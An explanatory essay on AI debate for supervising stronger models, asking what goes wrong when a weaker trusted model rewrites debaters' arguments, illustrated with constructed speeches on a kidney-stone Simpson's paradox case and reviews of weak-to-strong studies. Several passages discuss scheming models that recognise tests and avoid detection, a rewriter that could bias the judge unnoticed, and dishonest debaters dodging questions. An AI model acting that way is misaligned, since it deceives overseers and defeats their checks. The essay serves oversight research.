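# When a weaker model rewrites the arguments of stronger AI debaters

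## Why would the rewriter be weaker than the debaters?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a zero-sum game for training models. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements before the judge names a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, at the other's expense.

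Nothing in these rules directly rewards truth. Irving and colleagues base their hope on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until one side has no good reply left, rather than weigh every fact about both places.

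This is also why the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if another copy of the program plays against it to the end, the novice can count the score. In the mathematical version of the argument, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, quick computations) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. If the same judge checks a single proposed answer instead, it can settle only problems in NP, which researchers believe is a far smaller class. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested in each setting. In their own very small experiment, the judge was a program that guessed handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

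Style complicates debates in ordinary language in a way that it doesn't complicate debates about pixels. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts towards the side using them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five model judges strongly preferred text with formatting marks to plain prose with identical content. Debaters trained to win can pick up such habits. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In early runs the critic's texts grew long and it won on almost every problem. A word limit stopped that, but it also left the critic without enough room to explain a subtle error properly.

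Another possible remedy is to have a third model, the rewriter, restate each debater's text in the same plain, even tone, and to show the judge only the restated versions. If the two sides sound alike, the judge has to compare mostly their claims and reasons. But a neutral tone doesn't stop a debater from being evasive. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes informal debates in which the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the exchange away from the weak parts of the case.

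Researchers in other fields already give models instructions of this kind. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite consumer complaints in a standard style, with instructions to preserve every fact and every allegation, "including its strength and certainty". A prompt in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) asks a model to restate an argument without emotional language while keeping its stance. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) removes any sign of whether a person or an AI wrote peer-review sentences, and its rules also forbid modal hedges, words like "may" and "probably". That could be harmless when the aim is to hide authorship, but in a debate a claim may be true only with its hedge. None of these instructions was written for debate, and no published experiment appears to put such a rewriter between stronger debaters and a judge.

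### From trust to weakness

The rewriter controls everything the judge sees. A rewriter with a preferred answer could favor it without inventing anything, by changing "shows" to "suggests" on one side or dropping an awkward condition, and a judge without the originals could not notice. Unlike a debater, the rewriter has no opponent with a reason to expose its cheating. So whoever runs the debate wants a trusted model in this role, meaning one they believe is not pursuing hidden aims.

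A model's limited ability could justify that belief. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) takes its terms from AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they may be working against their users. It defines untrusted models as "models capable enough that we cannot rule out strategic misalignment". A model therefore counts as untrusted because of what it might be able to do, even if nobody has caught it doing anything wrong.

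*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such a definition. Scheming means pursuing undesired goals while avoiding detection, and it requires a certain level of capability. That same capability can make a model's unintended behaviour difficult or even impossible to detect, so good test results are hard to interpret. A strong model that behaves perfectly in every test may be honest, or it may have recognised the tests. The second explanation is much less plausible when a weak model behaves well. A model that loses track of a long argument would probably also struggle to keep a secret plan going across thousands of debates.

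Debate exists to supervise systems whose work is hard to check, so the debaters will tend to be the most capable models a developer has. Using another copy of the same model as the rewriter would bring back the suspicion that debate is supposed to handle, which leaves smaller or older models for the role.

Debate researchers already treat a model judge as both trusted and weaker than the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe the judge as either a human or a "weaker, trusted model". Kenton and colleagues expect developers may naturally use a previous-generation model to oversee the training of the next. The same reasoning applies to a rewriter, which has at least as much opportunity to mislead as a judge.

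### How firm is the link?

The rewriter would tend to be weaker than the debaters, but this depends on which kind of evidence people have that a system is safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes several arguments a developer might give for this. An inability argument is that the system could not manipulate people even if it tried. A control argument is that the safeguards would hold against the system, and it relies on human testers being able to devise attacks at least as good as the system's own. Both arguments hold only while the system's ability stays below some threshold, so both eventually fail as systems improve. A trustworthiness argument is instead that the system could manipulate people but reliably behaves as intended.

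Inability arguments can only justify trusting weak models, but a trustworthiness argument could justify trusting a strong one. If a rewriter were as capable as the debaters and there were good evidence of its honesty, the problem discussed here would not arise, because the rewriter would understand the arguments it restated.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* describes training a weak trusted model on the outputs of a strong untrusted one, in the hope that the trusted model picks up the skills but not the misalignment. If this worked, the trusted model would be more capable, which would narrow the capability gap, the difference in ability between the debaters and the rewriter. But the idea is hard to test directly because a test needs models that strategically evade audits, and no model that researchers have built for such tests does so reliably.

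If we had a fully trusted and fully capable model, we could also just ask it the question or let it judge the debate. Rewriting by a weaker model is worth considering mainly because no such model exists yet.

Weakness makes a long deception unlikely, but it does not make a model even-handed. A small model might unintentionally make unfamiliar claims sound more like familiar ones, which could favour one side quite consistently. Trust here concerns the rewriter's aims, so a trusted rewriter may still be incompetent.

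### Weaker than the debaters, but what about the judge?

The judge's ability also matters, separately from the gap between the rewriter and the debaters. If the rewriter is weaker than the judge, it may garble an argument that the judge could have followed in the original, as when a small model restates chemistry for a chemist. If the two are equal, for instance because one model does both jobs, the rewriter will tend to make mistakes where the judge would have made them anyway, though it may add others. This could easily become the common case, because a developer who wants trusted models in both roles, and has one best trusted model, will be tempted to use it twice. If the rewriter is stronger than the judge but weaker than the debaters, it may understand part of what the judge would have missed and put that part in simpler words. This is the most hopeful ordering, and it is most likely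 when the judges are lay humans.

These orderings may change from one question to the next. A small model may know more organic chemistry than a lay judge, yet fail to follow a ten-step argument that the judge could work through on paper.

Debate studies have given debaters an advantage over judges in several ways. Some give the debaters more information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let human debaters read a short story that the human judges could not see, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) did the same with models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead chose debaters that solve more of the tasks on their own than the judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026)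 relied on general benchmark rankings.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | What puts the debaters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | Access to the story |
| Elasky and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Success on the tasks |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Success on the tasks |
| | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Success on the tasks |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Success on the tasks |
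| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the tasks |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Greater potential, which training brings out |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and others; also people | Benchmark rankings |

A gap in information and a gap in skill affect a rewriter differently. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was the larger and generally more able model, and the debaters knew more only because they had read the story. A rewriter that had never seen the story could still restate the claim that a family in it is travelling to make money. It would have more trouble restating a proof it could not follow, and only a gap in skill creates that difficulty.

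Many of the pairs are also closely related models, one size or one release apart. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters share similar architectures and training data, and that a weak trusted model overseeing a much stronger untrusted one may fail in qualitatively different ways. For the same reason, these pairs may be a poor guide to how a rewriter would perform.

### Who reads the rewrite, and who can answer it?

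In an ordinary debate, the judge and both debaters read the same speeches. Kenton and colleagues, for example, hide each debater's private reasoning but show its response to both the judge and the other debater. Adding a rewriter creates two versions of every speech, so the designer must decide which one the opponent reads.

Debaters who read each other's original arguments can respond to the real claims, but a judge who reads only the rewrites may not follow their replies. Suppose Bob says that an expedited passport takes two weeks if the traveller applies in person, and the rewriter leaves out the condition. If Alice reads Bob's original, she may reply that the passport office is closed this month, which will seem irrelevant to the judge, who hasn't read that anyone must visit an office. If Alice reads the rewrite, her reply will fit what the judge has read, but she can attack Bob for ignoring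 a condition he stated, and he may be blamed for the rewriter's mistake.

The other decision is whether Bob sees his rewritten speech while he still has a turn left. If he does, he can put the condition back. Existing formats vary widely in how much opportunity they give debaters to make such corrections. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debaters write their openings simultaneously and then take turns until the judge ends the debate. The judge also writes comments and reports a current probability for each answer, so a debater may find out that the judge has misunderstood a point and try again. Carro and colleagues give each side three simultaneous turns.

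In the basic format of Kenton and colleagues, the solver writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides, so neither debater could repair a bad rewrite. Their longer format adds a rebuttal by the solver but no further turn for the critic, so only the solver could correct a rewrite. Elasky and colleagues found that dropping rebuttals made no measurable difference to their judges, and they suggest a shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict. But their debates had no rewriter. With one, the shorter sequence would also remove the turn in which a debater could restore a condition lost in the rewrite.

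Even if Bob has a turn left to correct the rewrite, the correction goes through the same rewriter, which may drop the condition again. No debater can correct the rewrite of its last speech, because it has no turns left.

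## How does a rewriter spoil an argument it cannot follow?

A rewriter may drop the condition from Bob's claim about expedited passports because it does not realise that applying in person matters to the answer. Or it may realise this but lose the condition while fitting the claim into one short, plain sentence. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) makes the same distinction between what a weaker paraphraser cannot understand and what it understands but cannot write.

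The judge reads the same faulty sentence, with a condition missing, whether or not the rewriter understood the original. The difference matters more to whoever wants to correct the sentence. A rewriter that understood the original may notice the missing condition when it rereads its work, but one that didn't will probably approve the same sentence again.

### A debate about kidney stones

A medical comparison makes the errors easy to see, because the whole dispute rests on eight numbers. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. B succeeded more often than A. *Confounding*, an essay on Léon Bottou's website,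 splits the same patients by the size of their stones:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A does better with both small and large stones, yet worse overall, because the two treatments were given to different mixes of patients. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, so about three quarters of A's patients had large stones and about three quarters of B's had small ones. Small stones are easier to treat by either method, so B's overall rate mostly reflects easy cases and A's mostly reflects hard ones.

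Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Stone size is a confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and the result. *Causal Confirmation Measures* corrects for stone size by giving both treatments the same mix of sizes. With the mix found among all 700 patients, A's rate would be about 83% and B's about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the pooled figures.

The pooled rates are a bad reason to prefer B, which is enough for the example, but none of this proves that A is better. Doctors chose the treatments, and *Confounding* points out that something else, such as whether an experienced surgeon was available, could have affected both the choice and the outcome. A's leads of six and four percentage points are also small for groups of this size, so they may be partly due to chance.

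Suppose two debaters argue about which treatment gives a patient the better chance of success. Alice argues for A and Bob for B. Their speeches, and all the rewrites that follow, are constructed illustrations rather than the output of any model. Alice writes:

> Treatment A has a higher success rate than B for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). B leads in the pooled figures only because doctors gave it mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat with either treatment. Stone size therefore confounds the pooled comparison. If no other difference between the patients explains the result, A gives patients a better chance of success whatever the size of their stones.

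Bob writes:

> Treatment B did better than Treatment A. It succeeded in 289 of 350 cases (83%), while A succeeded in 273 of 350 (78%).

Everything Bob writes is true, including his remark about the size of the groups. But he wrongly thinks these figures show which treatment would suit the next patient better.

### Misunderstanding Alice, or failing to restate her

To restate Alice's argument safely, a rewriter has to recognize that her second sentence explains why Bob's figures mislead. Someone could test this by asking it which treatment would probably lead if doctors had chosen by tossing a coin, a question Alice doesn't answer directly. If the rewriter answers treatment B, it has not followed the argument. If it answers treatment A but still restates the argument badly, it has failed to write an equivalent text.

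Language models do get this kind of statistics wrong. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on fifteen types of statistical pitfall. One type was Simpson's paradox, with data in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them within each age group. Each question came in five versions. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest gives no hints. Averaged over all fifteen pitfalls, the small model Llama3.1-8b scored about 6% on the hardest versions and 28% on the easiest. The best model, GPT-o4-mini, scored about 18% and 61%.

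Hints clearly helped the models in the study, and Alice gives the rewriter far more than a hint, because she has already done the analysis. The rewriter also doesn't have to work from raw data, as those models did, and newer models may do better. So the scores make it plausible that a weak rewriter would misunderstand Alice, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

The other failure can happen even with ordinary sentences. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to paraphrase sentences by making one particular type of change. When ChatGPT got this wrong, it often made a different type of change, and even when it made the right one, it sometimes added others. One suggested explanation is that training data contains few pairs of sentences that differ in only one way. A rewriter in a debate needs a similar skill,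 since it should change only the tone of a speech. Newer models, including small ones, may well control their edits better than ChatGPT did.

Alice's word "confounds" is also hard to replace because no everyday word means the same thing. A plain version needs a whole clause, such as "makes B look better than it is, because B got the easier cases". A rewriter told to be brief may fully understand "confounds" and still replace it with a single word that means something else.

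### Losing part of the argument

Flattening is a rewrite that drops the conditions, qualifications or steps on which an argument depends. The simplest case is a dropped condition. Alice's first sentence might become:

> Treatment A has a higher success rate than treatment B.

The rewritten sentence is grammatical and easier to read than the original, but it omits the words "in each size group", so Bob's figures now seem to refute Alice's claim. The judge would conclude that she had misread the table or was bluffing, and would probably trust the rest of her speech less.

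Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) give a similar example in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, which classifies errors in simplified scientific texts. The finding that aspirin reduces the risk of heart attack in people over 50 but not in younger people is simplified to the claim that aspirin reduces the risk. They also point out that the importance of a fact depends on the audience and the purpose. In a debate it also depends on the opponent. Alice's condition matters so much because Bob relies on the pooled rates, and a rewriter that sees only her speech may not have that information.

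Her last sentence contains another condition, that no other difference between the patients explains the result. Without it, she sounds more confident:

> Treatment A gives patients the better chance of success.

If Bob then mentions the experienced surgeons, the judge will think he has caught her overclaiming, although she had allowed for exactly this possibility.

A rewriter can also flatten an argument while keeping every fact in it, by listing dependent steps as separate points. Alice's first two sentences might become:

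> - Treatment A did better with small stones (93% against 87%).
> - Treatment A did better with large stones (73% against 69%).
> - Treatment B did better in the pooled figures.
> - Doctors gave treatment B mostly to patients with small stones.
> - Small stones are easier to treat by either method.

This is tidy and every line is true, but it doesn't show the judge that the last two points explain the third. The third now looks like a point for Bob, and the fourth could even look like a recommendation, as if doctors had chosen B because it works well on small stones.

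Comparing the facts in the two texts would not expose this error. Vendeville and colleagues treat a text as a set of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Lost content is then the important facts in the source that the generated text leaves out. Alice's list leaves out none of them. She lost the "only because" that connected the facts, which a comparison of separate facts does not check.

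The same change could help a debater who is wrong. If a conclusion depends on five steps in a row, one bad step leaves it unsupported. But a judge who sees the steps as five separate points may reject one and still be impressed by the other four.

Shortening can remove the reasoning altogether:

> Treatment A did better with small stones and with large stones, although treatment B did better overall.

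This version keeps the condition about stone size but drops the explanation. The word "although" also makes B's lead seem like a concession, when Alice's point was that the lead is misleading. A judge who doesn't know Simpson's paradox may suspect an arithmetic mistake, because a treatment that does better in both groups seems bound to do better overall. The sentence reads smoothly, and a reader who already knew the paradox could work out what Alice meant, but most judges in her debate would not know it.

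A shorter text may leave out what its reader most needs. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which deals with simplified legal texts, gives the example of a clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. The simplified clause could still be a good sentence, but someone relying on it could badly misjudge what they would be paid.

### Changing what the argument claims

A misrendering is a rewrite that states something the original did not say. The boundary with flattening is not sharp, since dropping a condition can turn a true claim into a false one. But a misrendering can also happen without anything going missing, for example when the rewriter swaps a quantifier, a word that says how many cases a claim covers:

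> Treatment A has the higher success rate in some size groups.

Alice wrote "in each size group". The rewritten sentence again reads well, but the judge would now suppose that B leads in the other groups and that the evidence is mixed. Bob's pooled rates would then look like a fair way to settle the matter.

If A leads in each group, then it also leads in some, so a rewrite that changes "each" to "some" still follows logically from the original. A program that checked only for this would accept the rewrite. But people who write "some" usually mean "not all", and a judge will read it that way.

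Technical terms cause a different problem, because a common word may resemble the term without sharing its meaning:

> Stone size makes the overall comparison confusing.

In everyday English, "confound" means "baffle". Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, responded to a discussion of the kidney-stone study under the heading "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians", which seems to play on the everyday and statistical meanings. A rewriter that takes the word only in its everyday sense will replace Alice's claim that the pooled comparison is tilted towards B with the weaker claim that it is hard to interpret. A judge who thinks the data are confusing may well fall back on the simplest number available, Bob's 83%.

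Terms that look ordinary may be riskier still, since nothing warns the rewriter that they have a special meaning. "Success" in this study means that the stones were gone or very small after three months. Suppose the rewriter writes:

> Patients recovered better after treatment A.

The judge may know that open surgery is a major procedure with a higher risk of complications, and so have good reason to doubt this claim, which Alice never made. *JUDGEBERT* also warns about replacing a legal term in some places but not others. If Alice's rewritten speech mentions "success" in one sentence and "recovery" in the next, the judge may think she is discussing two different measurements.

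Bob's speech can suffer from this too, in a way that helps him. He wrote that the groups were the same size, meaning that each had 350 patients. A rewriter might turn this into:

> The two groups of patients were comparable.

Now the judge reads that the patients were alike, which Alice denies. The rewriter has given Bob a false premise he never stated, in a sentence so natural that even Bob might not notice the change.

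The most misleading rewrites probably come from a rewriter that tries to make sense of what it reads. Alice's claim looks like a contradiction to anyone who doesn't know how it works. A rewriter might assume that she has made a slip, and "correct" it to something more familiar:

> Treatment A works better for large stones and treatment B for small ones, which is why doctors gave B mostly to patients with small stones.

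This is false, but it seems to make more sense than the truth, and it gives a reason for the doctors' behaviour. The judge would infer that each treatment suits some patients, and might choose B because it leads overall. The percentages for small stones would have exposed the mistake if the rewriter had kept them.

Du and colleagues found models making a similar substitution. They gave three models data on the health effects of a drink, which was called "HealthPlus" in some cases and "UltraSugar" in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. The demonstration was small, and the models were analysing data rather than restating an argument. Still, a model that disregards data because of a brand name might also let its expectations override Alice's argument.

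A familiar answer isn't always a naive one. In another example, Du and colleagues gave models real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether it showed bias against women. Some models said it did and others invoked Simpson's paradox, but a careful analysis supported neither answer. A model that has learned about a famous paradox may apply it where it doesn't fit.

For the same reason, the kidney-stone case would be a poor test of a real rewriter. It is a textbook example, so a model has probably seen the right explanation many times and might restore it even from a muddled speech. The errors are a greater danger in arguments the model has never seen.

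### Why are fluent errors hard to notice?

Several of these errors can occur in one speech. Suppose the judge reads this version of Alice's argument beside an accurate version of Bob's:

> Treatment A works better in some cases. Doctors often use treatment B for small stones, which are easier to treat. Stone size can make the overall results confusing.

The sentences each resemble something Alice wrote, but together they no longer make her argument. A sensible judge would pick Bob and have no reason to suspect the rewriter.

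When people misunderstand something, their explanations are often muddled, which alerts the reader. A language model can write smooth sentences about things it hasn't understood, so the reader loses that warning. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in machine translation, separates errors of grammar from errors of content and notes that when a model adds material the source does not support, the result is often fluent.

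A judge who can't see the original arguments can only check the rewrite for internal contradictions or conflicts with what they already know. Internal contradictions seem to be rare. Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of machine-simplified sentences, and only 23 marked a sentence as contradicting itself, although other errors were common. Outside knowledge may not help much either, since debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

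Even readers who have the original often disagree about whether a rewrite is faithful. Vendeville and colleagues had five annotators label the same 104 examples and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.38 for errors of fluency, 0.26 for errors of simplification (which include dropped conditions and lost content), and only 0.02 for errors of information, such as contradicting the source.

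Some of this disagreement may come from the annotators rather than the errors. The annotators included master's students in translation and technical writing, and when all five labelled eight examples a second time, only two annotators gave all the same labels as before. But a judge in a debate would usually have less time than these annotators, and no original to compare with the rewrite. The annotators for *JUDGEBERT* also had difficulty, and most were reluctant to say that a legal sentence and its simplification were equivalent.

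The automatic detectors that Vendeville and colleagues tried did little better. Given a faulty simplification and a sound one, the best detector rated the faulty one as more suspicious 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two detectors that generate questions and compare the answers managed only 51% and 52%. These systems are fairly old and small, and a current large model would probably do better.

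The debate format makes this problem worse because Bob has nothing to gain by telling the judge that Alice's original argument was stronger than the rewrite. Only Alice has a reason to complain, and she can do so only if she sees the rewrite in time.

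## How well do weaker models follow stronger ones?

Many of the errors in Alice's rewritten speeches happen because the rewriter has not understood her argument. Nobody has measured how often that would happen in a real debate. But researchers have tested how well small models finish a stronger model's reasoning and how well they judge whether a stronger model is right. These related tasks give some idea of how well weak models understand stronger ones.

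### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful such traces are to much smaller models. They collected 84,396 traces from twelve openly available models answering questions from competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT).

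They took traces that had reached the right answer and cut each one at many points, three sentences apart. A small model received the question and everything before the cut, and had to carry on from there to an answer. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. If a trace spells out its reasoning, even a weak model should be able to finish it from an early cut. The main measure of this, called first-order transfer utility, is an average:

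> transfer utility = [A(2) + A(4) + A(6) + … + A(100)] ÷ 50

Here A(x) is the share of correct answers when the small models have seen the first x% of the traces. If a small model fails at every point up to 60% of a trace and succeeds at every later point, it succeeds at 20 of the 50 points, so the trace scores 0.4.

| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
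| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The most accurate model wrote some of the least useful traces. Across all models and question sets, Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

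That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The narrow margin of error reported, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling the traces, not the twelve models, so a different set of twelve could give quite a different figure.

Pooling the three question sets also exaggerates the negative correlation. The twelve models averaged about 83% on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while the small models scored lower with MATH traces (about 0.45) than with GPQA traces (about 0.55), perhaps because GPQA is multiple choice and a guess is sometimes right. Pooling would therefore produce a negative correlation even if a model's ability made no difference. Within each set, the published scores give correlations of only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT. With twelve models, we can't distinguish any of these from zero.

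Trace length mattered more, and longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of +0.68). On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 581 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, while Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote 2,164 and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 4,471. So a strong model is hard to follow when it skips steps, not simply because it is strong, and debaters working under a word limit would have to skip steps too.

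Kimi-K2-Thinking is a less convincing exception than its first place suggests. A trace may state its answer well before the end, and the small model then only has to copy it. When Roytburg and colleagues left out the cuts where the answer had already appeared, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT. DeepSeek-R1, which is just as accurate, stayed in the top three on all of them. GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA.

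A second measure, second-order transfer utility, depends on where in the traces the small model first succeeds. It is high if these points are spread evenly and low if they cluster, as they would if every trace revealed the answer in its first sentence. The two measures are negatively correlated (−0.51), so when traces help a lot on average, these points often cluster. A rewriter that shortened such a trace could lose most of its value by dropping one passage.

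Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B are weak by current standards, and better models scored much higher when given the same traces. On a sample of 151 MATH problems, Phi-3-Mini scored between 0.49 and 0.75, depending on which model had written the traces. Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size that was trained to reason, scored between 0.83 and 0.98. But largely the same models wrote the most useful traces for both.

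A model may also follow text better when a related model wrote it. When Qwen2.5-14B finished the traces, those written by models built on Qwen rose by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT. A developer might therefore want a rewriter from the same family as the debaters, but related models may also share blind spots.

The small models reached the right answer less often when they were given traces that ended in a wrong one. Transfer utility, which measures this, was about 33 percentage points lower than for correct traces. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions, since strong models tend to fail on those. But one side of every debate argues for a wrong answer, so a model that simply continues whatever it is given would be a poor reader of debates.

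### Checking a complete argument

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether small models could notice flaws in someone else's reasoning, which is different from finishing it. They gave the models complete traces and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the faulty traces contained the larger models' own mistakes, on questions that most of those models failed. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error in a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

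The results for Phi-3-Mini are below. The last two columns average its success on correct and faulty traces, so guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | Solves alone | Judges traces, planted errors | Judges traces, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 86.5% | 79.3% |
| LSAT | 20.3% | 64.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA | 27.0% | 56.9% | 54.2% |

Phi-3-Mini could solve only about a fifth of the mathematics problems, but it usually judged correctly whether a solution it hadn't written was sound. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use a weak rewriter. However, Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing on MATH.

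Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on the science questions was close to chance. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a reader can check arithmetic or formal logic from what is on the page, but checking a chemistry claim requires facts that a small model may not have and can't work out.

They found a similar divide when they asked whether traces with high transfer utility were also easier to check. On MATH, transfer utility correlated strongly with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of the traces it called faulty that really were faulty (+0.90 with planted errors and +0.87 with natural ones). On LSAT, it correlated with precision on planted errors (+0.82) but not with recall, the share of faulty traces that the model caught. On GPQA, the link with precision disappeared once they controlled for trace length.

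Some strong models' mistakes were much harder to catch than others'. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The comparison is rough because the models did not all fail on the same questions, but the large gap suggests that terse reasoning can hide errors from a weak reader.

A small model could check from the text of Alice's speech that A has the higher rate in each size group, and perhaps work out why the pooled rates are misleading. It could not check that doctors gave B mostly to patients with small stones, though it could still copy the claim.

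### Does a debate help a weak judge?

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compare this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

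They scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how many included the judge's own check, such as running an example through the program.

| Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checks without a critic | Checks with a critic |
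|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the top three judges, mainly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, though, Qwen3.5-35B's gain shrank to 7.3 points. The last two judges' gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Those two also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the critic had said.

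*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and describes the pattern as an ability floor. Judges below the floor summarise arguments, and when they do try to check something, they make elementary arithmetic mistakes.

It isn't clear what ability the floor measures. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. Elasky and colleagues find that the critic also has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The critic was no better in either of the pairs where debate failed, so we can't tell from five pairs whether debate failed for that reason or because of the lack of checking.

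The mathematics results also depend on what we compare debate with. gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate, which was higher than its 0.682 with consultancy but slightly lower than the 0.750 it scored when it saw only the proposer's solution. Qwen3-4B scored 0.575 with debate and 0.625 with the solution alone. Seeing a stronger model's arguments did not help either judge and may have lowered their scores.

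Even the successful judges may not have understood much. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes its errors on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, the judges were told to check for themselves, but a judge can write out a check and then side with the critic anyway, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that they were "likely just rubber stamping".

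Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The debate score, for which the judge also had a critic's opinion, rose only from 0.833 to 0.837.

Deferring to the critic works in this format because the critic is free to agree with the proposer, so its opinion is useful evidence. A commenter on the post objected that this sounds more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. When two debaters must argue for opposite answers, each insists that it is right, so a judge has to look at the arguments to decide which to believe.

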